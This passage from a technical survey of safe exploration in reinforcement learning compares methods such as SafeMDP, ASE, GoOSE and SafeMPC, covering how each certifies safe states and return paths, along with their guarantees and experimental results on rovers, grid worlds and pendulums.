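| Return without safety | Crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe action |
| Random actions | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

The rover that ignored safety still checked that it could return, but the check had no effect. Mars was flat in the transition model, so there was a route between any two squares. In this experiment, whether a move is one-way depends on the heights, which affect only the safety values. A return check is useful here only if it rejects routes that the rover can't yet show to be safe.

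The rover without a return requirement did better than its poor result suggests, because it failed by getting stuck rather than by attempting a steep climb. A designer who cared only about damage might accept this, although nobody could free the rover on Mars.

The rover's way of choosing targets may also have contributed to its failure. The run failed because no safe path led to the next target. A rover that then picked a closer target might have kept exploring, at least within the area where it was trapped. The map also contained a crater with no way out, where a return requirement is especially useful. The requirement would have excluded very little on a plain where every safe move is reversible, so we can't tell from one map how often it matters.

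The comparison with the version without expanders is easier to interpret. Both versions were safe and required a way back to the safe set, so the difference in the area they explored came from how they chose measurements. The version without expanders measured the most uncertain safe move, whether or not the result could help it explore further.

### A fixed β weakens the guarantee

For the Mars rover, Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2 instead of using the value that the theorem requires, because that value makes the agent very cautious. They say that this choice aims at safety in each iteration, not over all iterations together.

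With the experiment's settings and a permitted risk of 5%, the theorem's formula gives an interval of at least 199 standard deviations on either side of the estimate at the first measurement. Even after the rover had measured a square's height, the interval would extend about 15 metres above and below the estimate, while the rover may climb only 0.47 metres per square. β also grows with every measurement, so the rover would need an impractical number of measurements before it could certify a single new move.

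With β fixed at 2, the interval extends √2, or about 1.41, standard deviations each way. If the GP models the terrain correctly, the true value falls below the lower bound about 8% of the time. These risks add up over moves close to the threshold, as they do over the warehouse robot's repeated trips. In practice, most moves have some margin, and the gap between the 25-degree threshold and the rover's 30-degree limit adds some protection.

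The experiment also departed from the theorem by using the GP's intervals directly to decide which moves were safe, and the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. The rover's safety therefore depended heavily on the kernel. The researchers had to tune its settings to make the rover both safe and able to explore, partly because the map had only one height per square metre. The experiment shows that a tuned version can work on real terrain, but the 1 − δ guarantee does not cover that version.

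### When the agent also wants reward

SafeMDP tries to explore everything it safely can, but most agents also have a task to perform. In *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*, by Wachi, Sui and colleagues, the agent aims to maximize its total discounted reward while limiting the probability that it enters an unsafe state. It still learns safety values with a GP, but must divide its time between learning what is safe, learning where the rewards are and collecting the rewards it has already found.

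An agent can simplify this choice by first expanding the safe set and then looking for the best policy inside it. However, it may spend a long time certifying states that offer no useful reward.

### Random transitions and unknown dangers

SafeMDP's return operator is too weak for a robot that may skid, because it would count a state as returnable if an action could lead back to the safe set, even if the same action might send the robot over a cliff. Shinde and colleagues adapt SafeMDP's operators to random transitions with known probabilities. They measure danger instead of safety, so a state is unsafe if its value q(x) is above a threshold q_T.

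The immediate-safety operator works much like SafeMDP's rule. It adds a state x if some state z already in the set satisfies

u(z) + L × d(x, z) + ε ≤ q_T,

where ε is an allowance for noise. The operator repeats this test until it adds no more states. Call the result I.

The stochastic-return operator then removes states from which the robot cannot be sure of returning to the current safe set S. It evaluates Doyen and van den Bogaard's nested formula with S as the target and I in place of the set of all states. A state therefore stays only if some action there has a chance of bringing the robot closer to S and no chance of taking it outside the remaining states.

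Return to the safe set must be certain, but it may take any number of steps, as in the example of the warehouse robot's sticking door. The paper's formal definition requires a sequence of actions that is certain to lead back. When transitions are random, however, the robot may need to see which state it has reached before choosing its next action. The operator allows for this, so it can accept states that the definition, read literally, would exclude.

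Moving towards a state can be dangerous even if the state itself is safe and a return from it is guaranteed. The stochastic-arrival operator therefore starts from the current safe set and adds a returnable state only if some action could lead to it and every state that action could lead to is returnable. It then repeats this step from the states it has added.

Suppose the move from square 1 to square 2 now has a one in ten chance of ending on a fifth square with no exit. The fifth square may be harmless, but it fails the return condition. Square 2 passes that condition because the robot can continue through squares 3 and 4, but it fails the arrival condition because the only move to it might end on the fifth square. Squares 3 and 4 also fail the arrival condition because the robot can reach them only through square 2.

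The guarantee is certain only with respect to the random moves. The robot's classification of states as safe still depends on having the right list of possible next states and on the GP's confidence bounds, which are correct only with high probability. Unlike SafeMDP, the method has no theorem showing that the robot will eventually explore everything it safely can.

### What is safe and what might be safe

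Shinde and colleagues run the three operators twice, once with the upper bound on danger and once with the lower bound. The first run gives the pessimistic safe set, where the robot may travel. The second gives the optimistic safe set, which also contains states that further measurements may show to be safe.

In the original car park, where no move is random, the first measurements put the grip on square 1 between 1.5 and 3.1. The pessimistic set contains only square 1, because square 3 may be too slippery. The optimistic set contains all four squares, because if the grip on square 1 were 3.1, square 3 would be safe and would complete the way back. Because the sets differ, more measurements on square 1 could be worthwhile, but the robot is still not allowed to leave that square.

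The robot uses the optimistic set to look for a path to a goal. It picks promising states that are in the optimistic set but not the pessimistic one, then measures nearby uncertain states where it can already travel safely. Its planner assumes that each action leads to the most likely next state and replans when the robot lands elsewhere. This assumption is safe only if the robot still checks every possible outcome before it moves.

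### Continuous spaces and moving objects

The certain-return requirement applies only to the finite-state version. In continuous space, the robot can be at any point, and complicated sets of points are hard to track. Shinde and colleagues therefore drop the return condition and check only that the robot will be safe where it lands. They acknowledge that the robot can get stuck.

The motion model makes guaranteed return impossible because it adds unbounded Gaussian noise to each move. Every move therefore has some chance, however small, of ending outside any bounded safe region. A designer would have to bound the noise or accept a return probability below 1.

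The arrival check in this version combines the GP's uncertainty with the spread of places where the robot may land. It approximates the resulting danger value with a Gaussian distribution and allows the move if the upper confidence bound is below the threshold. This is weaker than checking every possible landing place, because a small dangerous area may have little effect on the mean and variance.

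The robot could also pass through danger between two safe points. If it moves a distance d and the danger value changes by at most L per unit of distance, the value along the way can exceed the larger endpoint value by at most L × d/2. Shinde and colleagues therefore lower the threshold by L/2 times the longest possible move.

A third version is for a robot arm that must push past unknown objects without tipping them over. It learns the danger of each object in terms of the arm's position relative to that object, so the measurements remain useful after the object moves. The arm may go only where it is safe with respect to every object. As objects move, the safe set can shrink and cut off the arm's route back, so this version doesn't guarantee return either.

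### The experiments with random transitions

Shinde and colleagues first simulated a ground robot on eight maps with hazards such as craters and quicksand. In the grid version, the robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.35 and otherwise slipped diagonally to one side. They compared their method with a version of GoOSE, a goal-directed successor to SafeMDP, that checked only the intended next state.

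They also tested the continuous version on the same maps and the object version with a simulated arm. In some runs, β fell by 1% whenever the robot found no useful state to measure, down to a minimum of 1.45, which made the robot less cautious. In the object test, every method could lower β in this way. The table gives the results for the version of the arm's method that assumed more randomness.

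| Test and method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: Shinde and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Grid: baseline | 35% | 65% |
| Continuous: Shinde and colleagues | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Continuous: Shinde and colleagues, falling β | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Continuous: baseline | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| Continuous: baseline, falling β | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| Objects: Shinde and colleagues | 76.4% | 0% |
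| Objects: baseline | 36.4% | 50.9% |

The grid results are from 80 trials. If these are representative and independent, zero failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.7%, at 95% confidence. The baseline's high failure rate is unsurprising, since it accounted for only the outcome that occurred 35% of the time.

In the continuous test, about 23% of runs with a fixed β neither reached the goal nor broke the safety limit. Lowering β reduced this share to under 2%, which suggests that most of these robots had stopped because their safety bounds were too strict, not because they were physically trapped. Lowering β also raised safety violations from 6.8% to 9.9%. Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to poorly chosen GP settings.

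These results are good evidence that a robot should consider every likely outcome of a move, but they provide little evidence about the return condition. None of the tests compared the grid method with an otherwise identical method that didn't require return. The ground robot could also drive in all four directions, so it usually had a way back as long as it avoided the hazards. A map with one-way slopes, like the crater in SafeMDP's Mars experiment, would be a better test.

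In another test, a real robot arm had to push its way between snack cans weighted with rocks. It reached the other side in both an easy and a hard arrangement without tipping any can too far, while an arm that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over. This shows that the method can run on real equipment, but two arrangements are too few to estimate its reliability.

The method also requires designers to supply the Lipschitz constant, the GP's settings and the amount of randomness in the robot's moves in advance. They can choose cautious values, but the robot may then fail to reach its goal. In the object test, the robot reached its goal more often with the lower randomness setting, in 81.8% of runs, but broke the safety limit in 3.6%.

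Large environments are harder still because the time to update a standard GP grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so an update with ten times as many measurements takes about a thousand times as long. A coarser grid reduces the number of states to check, but Shinde and colleagues note that it requires a larger Lipschitz constant. The robot can then infer less about a neighbouring state from each measurement, and may leave more of the safe area unexplored.

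## Choosing what to sample so that a return path can be certified

To certify an edge pair, an agent has to learn about a route back by sampling similar pairs inside its safe set. But it doesn't know which pairs to sample, because it can't tell which route leads back without the data it is trying to collect.

An agent could get around this by sampling everything in its safe set until there is nothing left to learn. In a building with hundreds of doors, it would practise for every door, even if it only had to deliver parcels to one room. Roderick and colleagues designed ASE to certify only what the agent needs for its task. ASE chooses the edge pairs using a plan to the goal, then searches outwards from them to choose what to practise on.

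### A plan that assumes the best

The plan comes from Model-Based Interval Estimation (MBIE), an older exploration algorithm with no safety guarantee. The agent's data leave a range of plausible transition probabilities, and MBIE plans as if the most favourable ones were true. If they are, the agent collects the reward. If they aren't, the agent learns this by following the plan. The value of a pair under this assumption is

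Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ max_T′ Σ_s′ T′(s, a, s′) max_a′ Q(s′, a′),

where R is the reward, γ is the discount factor and T′ ranges over the distributions that the data still allow. The equation resembles the one for the worst-case return probability, except that the uncertain probabilities now take their best values.

ASE then computes the goal set, which contains every pair that the plan might use from the initial state under the same favourable probabilities. Looking |S| steps ahead is enough, because the plan can reach each of its reachable states by a path that never repeats a state.

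Algorithm 3 uses the goal set to choose edge pairs.

1. It computes the plan and the goal set, avoiding dangerous pairs and any pairs it has already ruled out.
2. If the whole goal set lies inside the safe set, it stops, because the agent can follow the plan safely.
3. Otherwise, it collects the edge pairs in the goal set, which are the actions by which the plan would leave the safe set. It passes them to Algorithm 4, which looks for something to practise on.
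4. If Algorithm 4 finds nothing, Algorithm 3 rules out these edge pairs and returns to step 1.

Early plans can be absurd because, if the agent has no data on an action, the most favourable assumption may be that the action leads straight to the goal. An absurd plan does no harm, since the agent doesn't follow it until the whole goal set is inside the safe set.

### One loose pair on a three-step return path

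Suppose a delivery robot's safe set covers a lobby and a kitchen. The robot's planned route to collect parcels goes through a side door into a corridor, but the door locks behind it. To get back, the robot must drive along the corridor, go down a ramp and push open a back door to the lobby.

When τ is 0.1, the robot can determine a pair's support once the confidence width is below 0.05. The table shows what the robot can practise on, assuming each analogue behaves identically to the pair it stands for.

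| Pair | Analogue in the safe set | Width |
|---|---|---|
| (lobby, side door) | A similar door in the lobby | 0.04 |
| (corridor, drive) | The lobby carpet | 0.04 |
| (ramp top, descend) | A short ramp in the lobby | 0.20 |
| (back door, push) | The kitchen door | 0.04 |

Three of the four pairs have known support, but the robot can't add any of them to the safe set. Algorithm 2, which enlarges that set, ignores the ramp pair because its width is too large. Without that pair, the robot has no known way from the corridor to the back door, so the side door and the corridor fail the return test. The back door fails too, because the robot can't reach it.

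Algorithm 4 uses a breadth-first search to find the pair responsible, examining all pairs one step away before those two steps away. The first round contains the edge pairs from the plan. The search treats each pair in a round as follows.

- If the pair's width is above τ/2, the search marks every pair in the safe set within a distance of τ/4 of it for practice.
- Otherwise, the robot knows where the pair can lead. The search puts every action at those next states into the next round, except for pairs that it has already examined, ruled out or found in the safe set.

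The search ends after the first round that marks something for practice, or when it has no more pairs to examine.

In the example, the first round examines the side door, which leads to the corridor. The second examines driving along the corridor, which leads to the top of the ramp. In the third round, the search finds that the ramp's width is 0.20 and marks the short ramp in the lobby for practice. The width must fall below 0.05, a quarter of its current value. Because widths are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, the robot needs about 16 times as many trials on the lobby ramp as it has had so far. Algorithm 2 then adds all four pairs at once.

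The search can't continue past a loose pair, because the state that pair leads to is not yet known. If the back door's width were also 0.20, the robot would practise on the lobby ramp first and discover that the back door needed practice too only after the ramp was solved. A long return path could therefore take many separate periods of practice.

The robot may also practise actions that turn out to be useless. Suppose there is a freight hatch at the top of the ramp and a similar one in the lobby. The search would mark the lobby hatch too, because the robot doesn't know whether the ramp or the hatch leads home. In Roderick and colleagues' experiments, the search avoided exploring the whole safe set, but they can't guarantee that it always will.

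### Switching between practice and the goal

Algorithm 1, the main loop of ASE, switches between three policies. While part of the goal set is still outside the safe set, the agent follows an exploration policy. This policy comes from a separate planning problem in which pairs marked for practice have a reward of 1, other safe pairs have a reward of 0, and all other pairs have a reward of minus infinity, which keeps the agent inside the safe set.

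When the whole goal set is safe, the agent may still be far from it, at a place where it was sampling. It then follows a switching policy, which is computed with the same penalties but with a reward of 1 for pairs in the goal set. Once it reaches the goal set, it follows the plan. These trips are always possible because the safe set is communicating.

ASE repeats its planning and search whenever it updates the safe set, so it can abandon a practice session early. If the robot learned in the lobby that doors like the side door never open, ASE would then look for another way to the parcels.

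### When there is nothing to practise on

Ruling out an edge pair relies on the earlier assumption about return paths, which the paper calls Assumption 5. For every safe set Z that contains Z₀, and every edge pair of Z that belongs to Z_safe, there must be a return policy on which every pair (s, a) outside Z has an analogue (s̃, ã) in Z with

Δ((s, a), (s̃, ã)) ≤ τ/4.

Under this assumption, if the search fails, safe return is impossible from every edge pair in the plan. Suppose instead that safe return is possible from one of them, and take the return policy that the assumption provides. At least one of the policy's pairs must still be loose, or Algorithm 2 would already have added the edge pair. The search can follow the policy through pairs with known supports until it reaches a loose one. By assumption, that pair has an analogue, so the search would have found an analogue to sample.

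Without the assumption, the conclusion can be wrong. Suppose the lobby has no ramp. The search reaches the top of the ramp, finds no analogue and stops. ASE then rules out the side door because the robot has nowhere to practise, even though the ramp may be safe.

This mistake can be permanent because ASE never takes a pair off its ruled-out list. The robot might later add a loading bay with a ramp to its safe set, and happen to collect enough data there to certify the side door. Algorithm 2 would then add the side door too, but the goal plan would still avoid it. Designers could clear the list whenever the safe set grows, but ASE would then have to repeat some searches.

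If Assumption 5 is false, the agent may earn less reward, but its safety isn't affected because the safety proof doesn't use that assumption. An incorrect τ or Δ, however, can make the agent unsafe.

The assumption is still very strong. Each new pair gets its support from a pair already in the safe set, which may have got its own from an earlier pair, and so on back to Z₀. If every action in Z₀ has a single outcome and the map α matches next states one to one, the agent can never certify an action with two possible outcomes. For example, a robot that has only driven on dry floors, where every move succeeds, has no pair to compare with a move on ice, where it may either succeed or slip.

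Roderick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may seem stringent, but argue that their guarantee needs it. They compare the agent with the best safe policy, which might use any part of Z_safe, so the agent must be able to certify all of Z_safe. SafeMDP, the method for unknown dangers, doesn't need such an assumption because its theorem covers only the states that the agent can certify from its own measurements.

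### The guarantee

Roderick and colleagues call an algorithm Safe-PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it meets two conditions:

- R(s_t, a_t) ≥ 0 at every time step t.
- V_agent(t) < V_safe(t) − ε at no more than N time steps.

V_agent(t) is the agent's expected future reward at time t, and V_safe(t) is that of the best policy within Z_safe from the same position. N must be polynomial in |S|, |A|, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ), 1/τ and H_com, which limits how long the agent needs to travel between states. (The printed definition has the second inequality the wrong way round, so it would limit the number of good steps.)

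Theorem 1 states that ASE meets both conditions, with

N = O( H m |S| |A| ln(1/δ) / (ε(1 − γ)) ).

H is a planning horizon that grows with H_com and 1/(1 − γ). The number of trials recorded for each pair is

m = O( (|S| + ln(|S||A|/ε̃)) / ε̃² ), where ε̃ = min(τ, ε(1 − γ)², 1/H²).

The proof shows that, at any step, the agent either acts nearly as well as the best safe policy or has a reasonable chance of soon making progress. Progress usually means sampling a state-action pair that the agent has tried fewer than m times, which can happen at most m|S||A| times. It can also mean reaching the goal set with the switching policy, which can happen at most m|S||A| + 1 times. Because both kinds of progress are limited, so is the number of poor steps.

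The proof also requires the optimistic plan's value to be at least that of the best safe policy. This holds only if ASE never rules out a pair in Z_safe, which Assumption 5 guarantees.

The bound is far too large to predict how long training would take. With 100 states, five actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it gives more than 3 quadrillion steps, even with every hidden constant set to 1 and H_com ignored. Roderick and colleagues say that the bound doesn't capture the benefit of directed search. It allows for m trials of every state-action pair, as if the agent had to explore everything, so the evidence that directed search helps comes from experiments.

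### Islands and platforms

The first test was a grid with a central island of 7 by 7 squares and four outer islands of 5 by 5, one of which held the goal. A strip of dangerous squares, one square wide, separated the central island from each outer island. The agent could move one square or jump two, but it slipped to one side of its target 60% of the time. Its initial safe set contained the central island, except the corners, and the actions certain to keep the agent there.

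The second was a platform game with three islands. The character could jump high from concrete but only low from sand, and a jump from ice was high or low with equal probability. The character had no control in the air, so a bad jump made failure certain before it landed. The first island had all three surfaces and formed the initial safe set, while the other two were concrete. Only a jump from concrete could get the character from one island to the next.

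Roderick and colleagues compared ASE with three methods that had no safety check: MBIE, R-MAX and ε-greedy, which usually takes the best known action but sometimes picks one at random. They gave all of them the analogies, because exploring without them would have taken too long. No existing method was both safe and reward-seeking in this setting, so they also built safe versions of R-MAX and ε-greedy that could use only pairs in the safe set. The last method in the comparison was Undirected ASE, which tries to certify every edge pair instead of only those in the plan. The table shows the average number of unsafe states each method reached.

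| Method | Island grid | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-MAX | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| ASE and the other safe methods | 0 | 0 |

MBIE did much better than R-MAX because it explores only where it estimates a high reward. But it still reached more than 80 unsafe states in each world because it can't check whether a promising action is safe before trying it.

The researchers also counted how often each agent chose an action whose value was more than 0.01 below that of the best safe action. In the five trials they plotted, ASE made far fewer such choices before it converged than any other safe method in both worlds.

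The comparison with Undirected ASE is the most informative, because the two methods differ only in which edge pairs they try to certify. The grid favours directed search, since an undirected agent also tries to certify jumps to three islands it doesn't need. In the platform game, ASE explored only the right side of the first island, where the concrete is, while Safe R-MAX also explored the rest. Directed search would save much less in a world where the agent needs most of the safe area to reach its goal.

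The tests were also easy because the first platform already had the concrete that the character needed to practise on, and the analogies were exact. The results therefore don't show how often ASE would rule out a useful action when good analogues are scarce.

### Certifying only the decisions that need it

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) applies the same idea when the agent knows where its actions lead but not which states are dangerous. Its algorithm, GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), adds a safety check to methods that have none. The method, called the oracle, suggests a state to visit, and GoOSE checks that state before the agent goes there.

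GoOSE checks each suggestion against a pessimistic set of states, where the agent may travel, and an optimistic set, which also contains states that could still turn out to be safe.

1. If the suggested state is in the pessimistic set, the agent visits it.
2. If not, GoOSE ranks the states whose safety is uncertain by how useful they are for reaching the suggested state. One such ranking puts states with the cheapest possible route to it first.
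3. It finds the highest-ranked states that a measurement inside the pessimistic set could prove safe. Among the measurements that could do so, it takes the most uncertain one.
4. It updates both sets. If the suggested state drops out of the optimistic set, the oracle has to suggest another. Otherwise, GoOSE returns to step 1.

SafeMDP chooses measurements in a similar way, but it treats every state it might add as equally useful. If GoOSE ranks all states equally, it makes the same choices as SafeMDP. GoOSE also enlarges its safe set faster. In a chain of states where the safety of each state implies the safety of the next, SafeMDP adds one state per round, while GoOSE adds the whole chain at once.

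The GoOSE theorem guarantees safety with high probability, whatever ranking the designers choose. It also bounds the number of safety measurements, but as with ASE, the bound is for the worst case, where the oracle's suggestions require GoOSE to explore everything it safely can. Only experiments can show how many measurements the ranking saves.

Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE on 800 artificial grid worlds, where the agent had to find a safe path to a goal. SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE. They then used maps of 16 places on Mars, with four pairs of start and goal points on each. The table gives the Mars results as percentages of SafeMDP's, including those for the reward-seeking method by Wachi and colleagues.

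| Measure | GoOSE | Wachi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the route travelled | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per round | 37.8% | 518% |

Wachi and colleagues' method required much less travel than GoOSE because it tries to minimize travel, while GoOSE tries to minimize measurements. A rover that takes hours to cross a field but seconds to measure a slope might be better off travelling less. However, their method doesn't guarantee that the rover will find a path even if one exists.

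These experiments provide little evidence about the return condition, because every safe move could be reversed and a way back always existed. In the artificial worlds, a move was equally safe in both directions. On Mars, the limit on slope steepness applied whether the rover went up or down. The savings came from a better choice of measurements.

### Recent methods

Shinde and colleagues choose measurements as GoOSE does, with one change that could waste some of them. GoOSE doesn't target states already known to be harmless, but their printed rule targets any state in the optimistic set that isn't yet in the pessimistic one. A state known to be harmless may be missing from the pessimistic set only because one step on the way back from it is uncertain. The robot could then keep measuring near that state until it has nothing left to learn there, when it should be measuring near the uncertain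 step.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) certifies whole policies instead of states or state-action pairs. A policy counts as safe if it brings the system back to the safe set and stays within all limits by a chosen margin. The agent tries policies that pass this test under pessimistic assumptions and uses the data to certify more policies. After enough trials, it has in effect certified every policy that is truly safe by that margin, except those it could learn about only by first trying a policy that might be unsafe. ASE assumes that there are no such exceptions (Assumption 5).

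*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) criticizes methods that enlarge the safe set before pursuing the task, because the agent spends its early training on a policy unrelated to that task. It also objects that the usual analysis of these methods covers only the final policy, so the agent may perform arbitrarily badly while it explores. The first criticism applies only in part to ASE, which explores separately from its task but uses the task to choose what to explore. The second doesn't apply, because ASE's theorem limits the number of poor steps over the whole run.

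SOOPER, the paper's own method, uses a single objective that adds two bonuses to the ordinary reward, one for learning about the environment and one for enlarging the set of policies the agent can safely use. The agent may choose only policies that stay safe under the worst model consistent with its data. Two weights set the size of the bonuses, so the agent can give up some reward now to learn something useful, whereas ASE always practises until its plan is certified.

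## Simpler rules: what they let through and what they miss

The full return-path check is demanding because the agent has to know the support of every pair on the way back, not just of the action it wants to try. ASE checks fewer edge pairs than Undirected ASE because it follows its plan, but each one still needs a complete return path. A designer might therefore prefer a simpler rule, but some of these keep the agent close to where it started, and others let it into places where it can get stuck or hurt.

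### Five rules on the warehouse example

The warehouse robot is back at its dock, H, and its safe set contains only (H, stay). It also has the supports of the nine harmless pairs outside that set. All five rules leave out dangerous pairs, but they differ in what they require of the next states.

- Never expanding: the robot uses only the pairs it was given.
- Edge-only: the robot adds an edge pair if all its possible next states are already in the safe set.
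- Bounded return: the robot adds a pair if it is certain to get back within a fixed number of steps.
- Closedness only: the robot adds every pair it can reach whose possible next states all have an action in the enlarged set, whether or not the pair leads back.
- Possible return: the robot adds every pair it can reach that gives it some chance of getting back.

The full check adds three pairs, (H, a), (B, r) and (C, r). The table shows how many of these each rule finds and what else it adds.

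| Rule | Pairs added | Correct pairs, out of 3 | Other pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never expanding | 0 | 0 | None |
| Edge-only | 0 | 0 | None |
| Bounded return | 1, which the robot can't reach | 1 | None |
| Closedness only | 7 | 3 | (H, c) and (E, stay); (H, d) and (F, y) |
| Possible return | 7 | 3 | (H, b) and (F, x), which can end in D; (H, d) and (F, y) |
| Full check | 3 | 3 | None |

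The edge-only rule adds nothing because all four untried actions at H lead somewhere new. Bounded return certifies (B, r), which leads home in one step. It rejects (C, r) because the door at C may stick any number of times, so it also rejects (H, a), which may lead to C. The robot can reach B only through (H, a) or (H, b), and (H, b) may end in the stairwell, so the robot can't use the one pair it has certified.

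A rule that checks only closedness admits two islands, the locked yard E and the icy ramp F. If the robot leaves the dock by choosing at random among a, c and d, it gets stranded after 1.5 trips on average. SafeMDP's rover also got stuck in its Mars experiment when it ran without a return requirement. Under possible return, the robot chooses among a, b and d, and its only way home from F is the risky action x. One trip in 15 then ends in the stairwell.

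If the supports are right, the first three rules never add a pair from which return is uncertain, but they can miss good pairs. The closedness-only and possible-return rules cannot reject a pair in Z_safe, the set of pairs from which safe return is truly possible, because certain return requires both closedness and some chance of return. Their coverage, the share of Z_safe that they certify, is therefore 100%, but they also add pairs outside Z_safe.

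Running both rules separately and keeping the pairs that satisfy both doesn't fix this. Five pairs satisfy both, including (H, d) and (F, y), which the full check removes only in its second pass.

Bounded return rejects no good actions when every action has a single known outcome, because a return path that never repeats a state takes a fixed number of steps. With random outcomes, it can reject very good actions. Suppose the robot's battery lasts 12 steps. The rule then rejects (H, a), even though a trip that begins with (H, a) exceeds 12 steps only if the robot lands at C and its first ten pushes all fail, which happens about once in 5,000 trips.

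However, a flat battery is a real danger, and the full check accepts (H, a) only because the model leaves the battery out. If the designers add the charge level to the state and treat a flat battery away from the dock as dangerous, the full check rejects (H, a) too.

### Why the edge-only rule never reaches a new state

The edge-only rule can add actions but never a new state. Let Z be the current safe set and S(Z) the states in it. By Roderick and colleagues' definition, an edge pair (s, a) is an untried action in a state that already belongs to Z, so

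S(Z ∪ {(s, a)}) = S(Z) ∪ {s} = S(Z).

The same is true of every later addition, so the states in the safe set are always those of Z₀, however much data the agent collects. If Z₀ has k states with |A| actions each, the rule can add at most k(|A| − 1) pairs, because each state already has at least one. The order of additions doesn't matter, because whether a pair qualifies depends only on its own support and the states in Z₀.

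These additions are safe. The new pair is harmless, and every state it can lead to already has an action in Z, so the enlarged set is closed. Z was communicating, so the agent can travel from any of those states to any other. The agent needs no separate return check because it never leaves familiar states.

In Roderick and colleagues' island grid, the agent's initial safe set covered 45 of the 149 harmless squares. Under the edge-only rule, it would have stayed on those squares and never reached the goal on another island. Still, new actions in familiar places can earn more reward, shorten trips within the safe set or serve as analogues for actions elsewhere.

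The edge-only rule suits an agent with little data because it requires only one support at a time. In a six-state world with τ = 0.1, ASE needs 8,828 trials before its confidence width is small enough to reveal a support. A four-pair return path with four separate analogues therefore takes about 35,000 trials, and the agent may gain nothing until it knows the last support. With the edge-only rule, it can gain a new action after every 8,828 trials.

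The edge-only rule also suits an agent with a large initial safe set. If Z₀ contains every state in Z_safe, the rule finds everything that the full check can find. This is because every pair in Z_safe starts in a state of Z₀ and, since Z_safe is closed, can lead only to states of Z₀. For example, if engineers have verified one safe way to move from every point on a factory floor, their robot can learn faster ways without checking longer return paths.

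Bıyık and colleagues' method for deterministic worlds uses the edge-only test to choose which unknown actions to try. It uses a bounded-return rule to enlarge the safe set, so its robot can still reach new states.

### A planned return in predictive control

All these rules work through lists of states and actions, but a pendulum or a car has infinitely many states. Engineers can avoid the list by having the controller plan one path back to the safe set from the current state. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again from the new state.

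*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) presents SafeMPC, an early method of this kind. The system's designers supply an approximate model of how it moves, and a Gaussian process learns the model's errors. The designers also supply a safe region and a backup controller that keeps the system inside it. For a self-driving car, the backup controller could simply hold the car near the centre of its lane at low speed.

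At each time step, SafeMPC does the following.

1. It plans T moves from the current state.
2. For each move, it calculates an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains the system's next state with high probability.
3. It accepts the plan only if every ellipsoid and every move stays within the system's limits, and the last ellipsoid lies entirely in the safe region.
4. It carries out the first move and plans again. If it finds no acceptable plan, it carries on with the previous one and hands over to the backup controller at the end.

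This is a form of bounded return. The safe region stays the same size, so the system is never more than T steps from it. ASE's agent can go further because its safe set grows.

The ellipsoids limit how far ahead SafeMPC can plan. When it predicts the next state, the error in each coordinate is at most

β σ + ½ L_∇h ℓ² + L_g ℓ,

where ℓ is the distance from the ellipsoid's centre to its farthest point. The first term is the Gaussian process's uncertainty at the centre, with σ its standard deviation and β the chosen multiple. The second allows for the curvature of the supplied model, and the third for how much the unknown error may vary across the ellipsoid. Since the last two terms grow with ℓ, uncertainty at one step creates more at the next.

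Suppose, for simplicity, each step multiplies the ellipsoid's radius by 1.5 and then adds 0.1. From a known position, the radius after one to five steps is 0.1, 0.25, 0.48, 0.81 and 1.32. If the safe region extends 1 unit from its centre, the controller can certify a return in four steps but not in five, even if it aims at the exact centre. Koller and colleagues slow this growth by letting each planned move depend on where the system actually is, so that later moves correct earlier deviations.

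SafeMPC provably keeps a system that starts in the safe region within its limits at every time step, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof is by induction. If SafeMPC accepts a new plan, that plan leads back to the safe region. If it doesn't, the old plan still leads there, and the backup controller takes over when that plan ends. The confidence intervals are all correct simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the risk doesn't accumulate over time.

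The proof assumes a known limit on how irregular the model's error can be. It also assumes that the backup controller keeps the system in the safe region. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that such a region and controller are hard to find for general systems.

The tests of SafeMPC used a simulated upright pendulum, half a metre long, whose motor was too weak to bring it back upright once it leaned too far. The supplied model understated the pendulum's mass and left out friction, and the Gaussian process started with 25 measurements from the safe region. In the first test, SafeMPC could start each of its 300 measurements from any state that was part of an acceptable return plan.

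With a horizon of T = 1, SafeMPC could take the pendulum only one step outside the safe region and soon learned little more. T = 4 worked best. With T = 5, the last ellipsoid was at first so large that SafeMPC explored too cautiously. The horizons ranked the same in a second test of 200 consecutive steps without resets. When SafeMPC also planned a separate five-step exploration path that shared only its first move with the return path, it learned more at every horizon except T = 1.

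These results show how the length of the return path affects learning, but they don't test the guarantee. The researchers measured the information gathered, not how often the pendulum fell, and they fixed β at 2 because the value the theorem requires can be too cautious. An extended version, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019), also describes learning to control a pole on a moving cart under safety constraints.

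### Exploring everything within return distance

A controller that never left the safe region would also satisfy SafeMPC's guarantee. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) adds a guarantee of full exploration. It assumes that the robot's dynamics are known exactly but the locations of hazards are not, the opposite of SafeMPC's assumption. As in SafeMDP, the robot learns a safety value from noisy measurements and keeps a lower and an upper bound on it for every point.

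A point is reachable and returnable if some path of duration at most T starts in the safe set, passes through the point and ends in the safe set, with the lower bound at least zero along the whole path. The robot picks any such point where the two bounds are at least ε apart, measures there and completes the path. It stops when no such points are left.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe with high probability and stops after at most n* measurements, where n* is the largest n that satisfies

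n / (β_n γ_n) ≤ C / ε².

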